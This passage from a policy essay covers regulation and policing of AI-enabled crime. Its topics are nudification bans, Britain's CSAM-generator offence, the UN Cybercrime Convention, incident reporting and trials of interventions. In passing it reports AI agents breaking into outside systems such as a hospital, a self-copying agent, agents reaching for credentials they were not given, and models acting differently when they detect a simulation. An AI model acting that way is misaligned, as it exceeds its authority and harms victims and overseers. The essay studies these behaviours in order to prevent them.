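Two features of agents also make prevention easier. First, a developer can correct a fault in a model for every customer who uses its service, whereas arresting one fraudster does not stop the others. Second, the consultancy has no wish to defeat the safeguards. The fraudster moved to free software to avoid the check, but a company that asked for a price report would usually be glad if its agent refused to break into a hospital.

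An AI developer can therefore influence several steps of the accident but only one step of the voice fraud, which is easily avoided. Policies that make developers responsible should work better against misalignment than against determined misuse. The exceptions are that customers in a hurry may loosen the limits, and that developers can't control people who run open models themselves.

### Banning the tool

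Governments have gone furthest against AI tools that make sexual images. The immediate cause was X's chatbot, Grok, which gained picture-editing features in late December 2025. Users produced an "avalanche" of sexual deepfakes of women and girls (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). Investigations into X followed under existing EU law, but lawmakers decided to add a ban to the AI Act.

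The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers CSAM and realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A developer can break the EU ban on nudification apps without wanting anyone to make nudified images. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) lists both selling systems intended for this purpose and selling systems without reasonable safety measures against it. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such measures. The ban treats an image generator without these measures like a car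 without a steering lock. Regulators and courts will have to decide what counts as reasonable, especially for open models that buyers can alter after the sale.

*How the EU plans to ban non-consensual 'nudifier apps'* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) describes a ban that covers users as well as companies. But the AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from users' duties, so national criminal law will have to deal with many of the people who make non-consensual nude images at home.

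Britain targeted offenders first. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning anything, including a program, file or online service, that is made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A company can commit the offence, and so can a director who consented to it. Someone accused of possession or supply has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the thing was.

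In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and describes the targets as people who optimise existing models, for example by training them on images of one child. The Internet Watch Foundation had found a web page with links to such models for 128 named victims. Parliament passed the Act in April 2026, but the official text still lists the section as not yet in force. Until it takes effect, owning one of these models remains legal in Britain, although the images are illegal.

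The British offence fills a gap in the EU ban because it applies to a person who has an altered model on their own computer. But it leaves the opposite gap, because a developer that releases a general image model with weak safeguards has not "made or adapted" it for abuse. Websites that host other people's models are not liable if they did not know what they held and remove it promptly once they find out. This gives them a reason to respond to complaints but little reason to look for illegal models themselves.

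The Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to hold these generators for testing. Otherwise, a developer cannot easily check whether its model will make illegal images without risking a crime. Britain has also created offences of supplying nudification tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) advises police on them. Platforms will have to remove intimate images within 48 hours, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

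### Treaties, codes and a proposed compact

The offender may live in a country from which police cannot easily get help. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is meant to solve that problem by having each country outlaw the same acts and share electronic evidence. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories, but three countries have ratified the treaty and 40 must ratify it before it takes effect. The United States has not signed. Russia, which first proposed the treaty, plans to ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

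The UN Cybercrime Convention does not mention particular technologies, so it treats fraud with a cloned voice like any other fraud. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe proposals for a protocol that would go further. Russia wants to add many offences, including criminal use of AI. China wants to outlaw the deliberate spread of false information with AI. It also wants to make companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using their services.

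China's last proposal would move responsibility towards the companies whose services offenders need, a shift that the voice-cloning script supports. In a country that punishes dissent as false information, it could also make payment firms enforce censorship. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Britain asks governments to show first that the convention is insufficient and that no other treaty fills the gap. That test is sensible, but nobody can yet judge whether the convention is sufficient, because it has never operated. Governments will discuss the protocol in January 2027.

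In *Wind of Change*, a paper for the Global Initiative, Tennant (2026) cites the convention's "faltering start" and the failure of the review mechanism for the UN's older treaty on organised crime as evidence that governments lack the will to act together. Even a well-run convention would help little with the hospital break-in, because its hacking offence covers only intentional acts.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers harm that nobody intended. It is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.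 Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, so an ordinary voice fraud would not count.

Signatories also promise to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit runs from when they become aware of the model's part in the incident. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare break-in 83 days after it happened. A five-day limit would have helped only if the company had noticed sooner. It is also unclear how far the code covers agents that a developer uses only internally.

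Britain's planned "Manchester Compact" is at a much earlier stage. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham set out four "guardrails" that he hopes the G20 group of large economies will accept under Britain's presidency in 2027. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check developers' work. AI should serve the public and stay "out of the hands of bad actors". The first guardrail concerns loss of control and the last concerns misuse, so the compact would cover both dangers in one document, unlike the police assessments.

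The compact has no text yet, and Burnham announced no penalties. The AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law. Once its offence for CSAM generators takes effect, Britain will be able to imprison people who alter a model to make abuse images, but without an AI law it can mostly just ask the companies that train models to be open about the risks.

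| Policy | Who must act | Position in early December 2026 | Does it cover harm nobody intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on AI-made sexual images without consent and CSAM | Developers, sellers and some users | Applies since 2 December | Partly, where safeguards are missing |
| Britain's offence for CSAM generators | People and companies that make, adapt, hold or supply them | Passed, not in force | No |
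| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Governments | 3 of 40 ratifications | No |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable models | In use, voluntary | Yes |
| Manchester Compact | Developers and governments | Proposed | Yes |

### A taskforce that police were asked to build

Police capacity is the remaining point of intervention. In 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published *AI and Serious Online Crime*. According to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, the paper found that criminal use of AI was at an early stage but accelerating, particularly in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams.

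The Alan Turing Institute proposed an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency's cybercrime unit, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025). The Home Office would fund the taskforce, which would be a single point of contact. It would collect data from all British police forces on how criminal groups use AI and work with companies to make such use harder. The Turing Institute also recommended that the AI Security Institute prioritise fraud when it tests models for misuse, and that police intelligence inform those tests.

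The National Crime Agency promised to "closely examine" the recommendations, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning*. It has made no known announcement since then that it created the taskforce. Parts of the idea have appeared elsewhere. The national centre PoliceAI helps forces adopt AI. The government's March 2026 fraud strategy included a £30 million Online Crime Centre to block scam messages and freeze accounts with the help of banks, telephone companies and platforms, according to the Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna*.

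The Online Crime Centre targets the steps of the fraud script where offenders have the fewest alternatives, so it may well prevent more fraud than the taskforce would have. But neither body has the job of logging how criminals use AI, and in August 2026 Lucente still found no systematic evidence of it. The taskforce's data would have been its most useful product and would have cost far less than the rest of the plan.

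### What police could offer AI safety institutes

Police have long experience of problems that alignment researchers are only starting to meet, such as incident reporting. British rules made in 2026 require platforms to register with the National Crime Agency and report the child abuse content they detect, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. Under earlier schemes, a duty to report everything produced too many reports. Nearly half of those that German police received from the American clearing house in 2024 had no relevance under criminal law. A register of AI incidents would need a clear threshold for reporting, such as any unauthorised access to a system outside the developer's own.

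Police should probably not run that register, because a company that fears prosecution has a reason to look less carefully for its own mistakes. Aviation authorities have addressed this problem by protecting pilots who promptly report honest errors. A safety institute could offer AI developers similar protection and refer cases with a suspected offender to the police.

Cross-border alerts would be easier to adapt. Interpol issues Purple Notices about criminals' methods and Orange Notices about events, people, objects or processes that pose a serious and imminent threat to public safety. An Orange Notice could describe a self-copying agent, the computers it uses and the traces it leaves without naming an offender. Interpol would have to decide whether this fits its mandate, which its constitution limits to ordinary crime. If the agent were breaking into computers, Interpol could reasonably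 treat the matter as a suspected offence until it was established otherwise.

Investigators also know how to preserve evidence so that a court can trust it. They copy a seized disk, record a digital fingerprint of the copy and log everyone who handles it. In the 2026 break-ins, the AI developers held the transcripts, chose which to search and published the conclusions. METR's access to Anthropic's records is an improvement, but an outside copy made as soon as a company reports an incident would protect both the victims and an honest company.

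The study of how offenders adapt could be crime research's most valuable contribution. If a tester blocks an agent's only route to a forbidden file and the agent stops, the tester has learned little. Someone trained on crime scripts would leave two or three other routes open and record which one the agent tried next.

Few police bodies can share any of this. Britain's AI Security Institute set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office in 2025, and abuse images were one of the team's first subjects. The team links the institute to the ministry responsible for police, but not directly to a police force. Japan's National Police Agency has a closer link, as it is among the government bodies that coordinate the country's AI Safety Institute. When governments launched an international network of such institutes in November 2024, neither Interpol nor Europol was a member.

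There are good reasons to keep police at some distance from safety institutes. The institutes depend largely on companies for access to unreleased models, and a company might refuse if a police officer worked alongside the testers. Civil liberties groups would also worry that police would use the position to ask for more data. A liaison officer who supplies intelligence about criminal methods, and receives information about a company only after a serious incident, would largely avoid both problems.

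### Testing the points of intervention

None of these arguments proves which measure works. For the voice fraud, a good trial would hold first payments for a random half of a bank's customers and compare the two groups' total losses to all fraud, so that any shift to card fraud would show up. The trial would have to be large, because if one customer in 10,000 falls for such a fraud each year, two groups of 10,000 would have only about one victim each. With a million customers in each group, a measure that halved the rate would leave about 50 victims in one group and 100 in the other, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Britain's refund rule started for every bank on the same day, so there was no comparison group.

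Smaller experiments can test advice to victims. *SCRIPTMIND* put three groups through the same simulated scam, and one group saw software predictions of the caller's next move throughout. This design can isolate the effect of a warning, but it cannot show whether people would heed one with their own money at stake, or how fraudsters would change their script once warnings became common.

Researchers could compare the image bans, because the EU's took effect before Britain's offence for CSAM generators did. They could track how many nudification services remain available to users in the EU and elsewhere, and how many victims report images. If the services disappeared but victims kept reporting images, offenders would probably have moved to software on their own computers, and there would be a stronger case for spending the next round of police money on the British approach.

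Harm by AI agents is harder to test because it is rare. Anthropic's July review found about one break-in for every 47,000 test runs. Researchers would need to see about 100 break-ins without a new limit to tell whether it had halved the rate, which would take about 4.7 million runs without the limit and as many with it. Simulations that provoke the behaviour more often need fewer runs, but a model that picks up signs of a simulation may behave differently in real use. A more practical approach is to record near misses during ordinary work, such as each time a control stops an agent from using a password it was never given, and to compare companies that use a particular control with those that do not.
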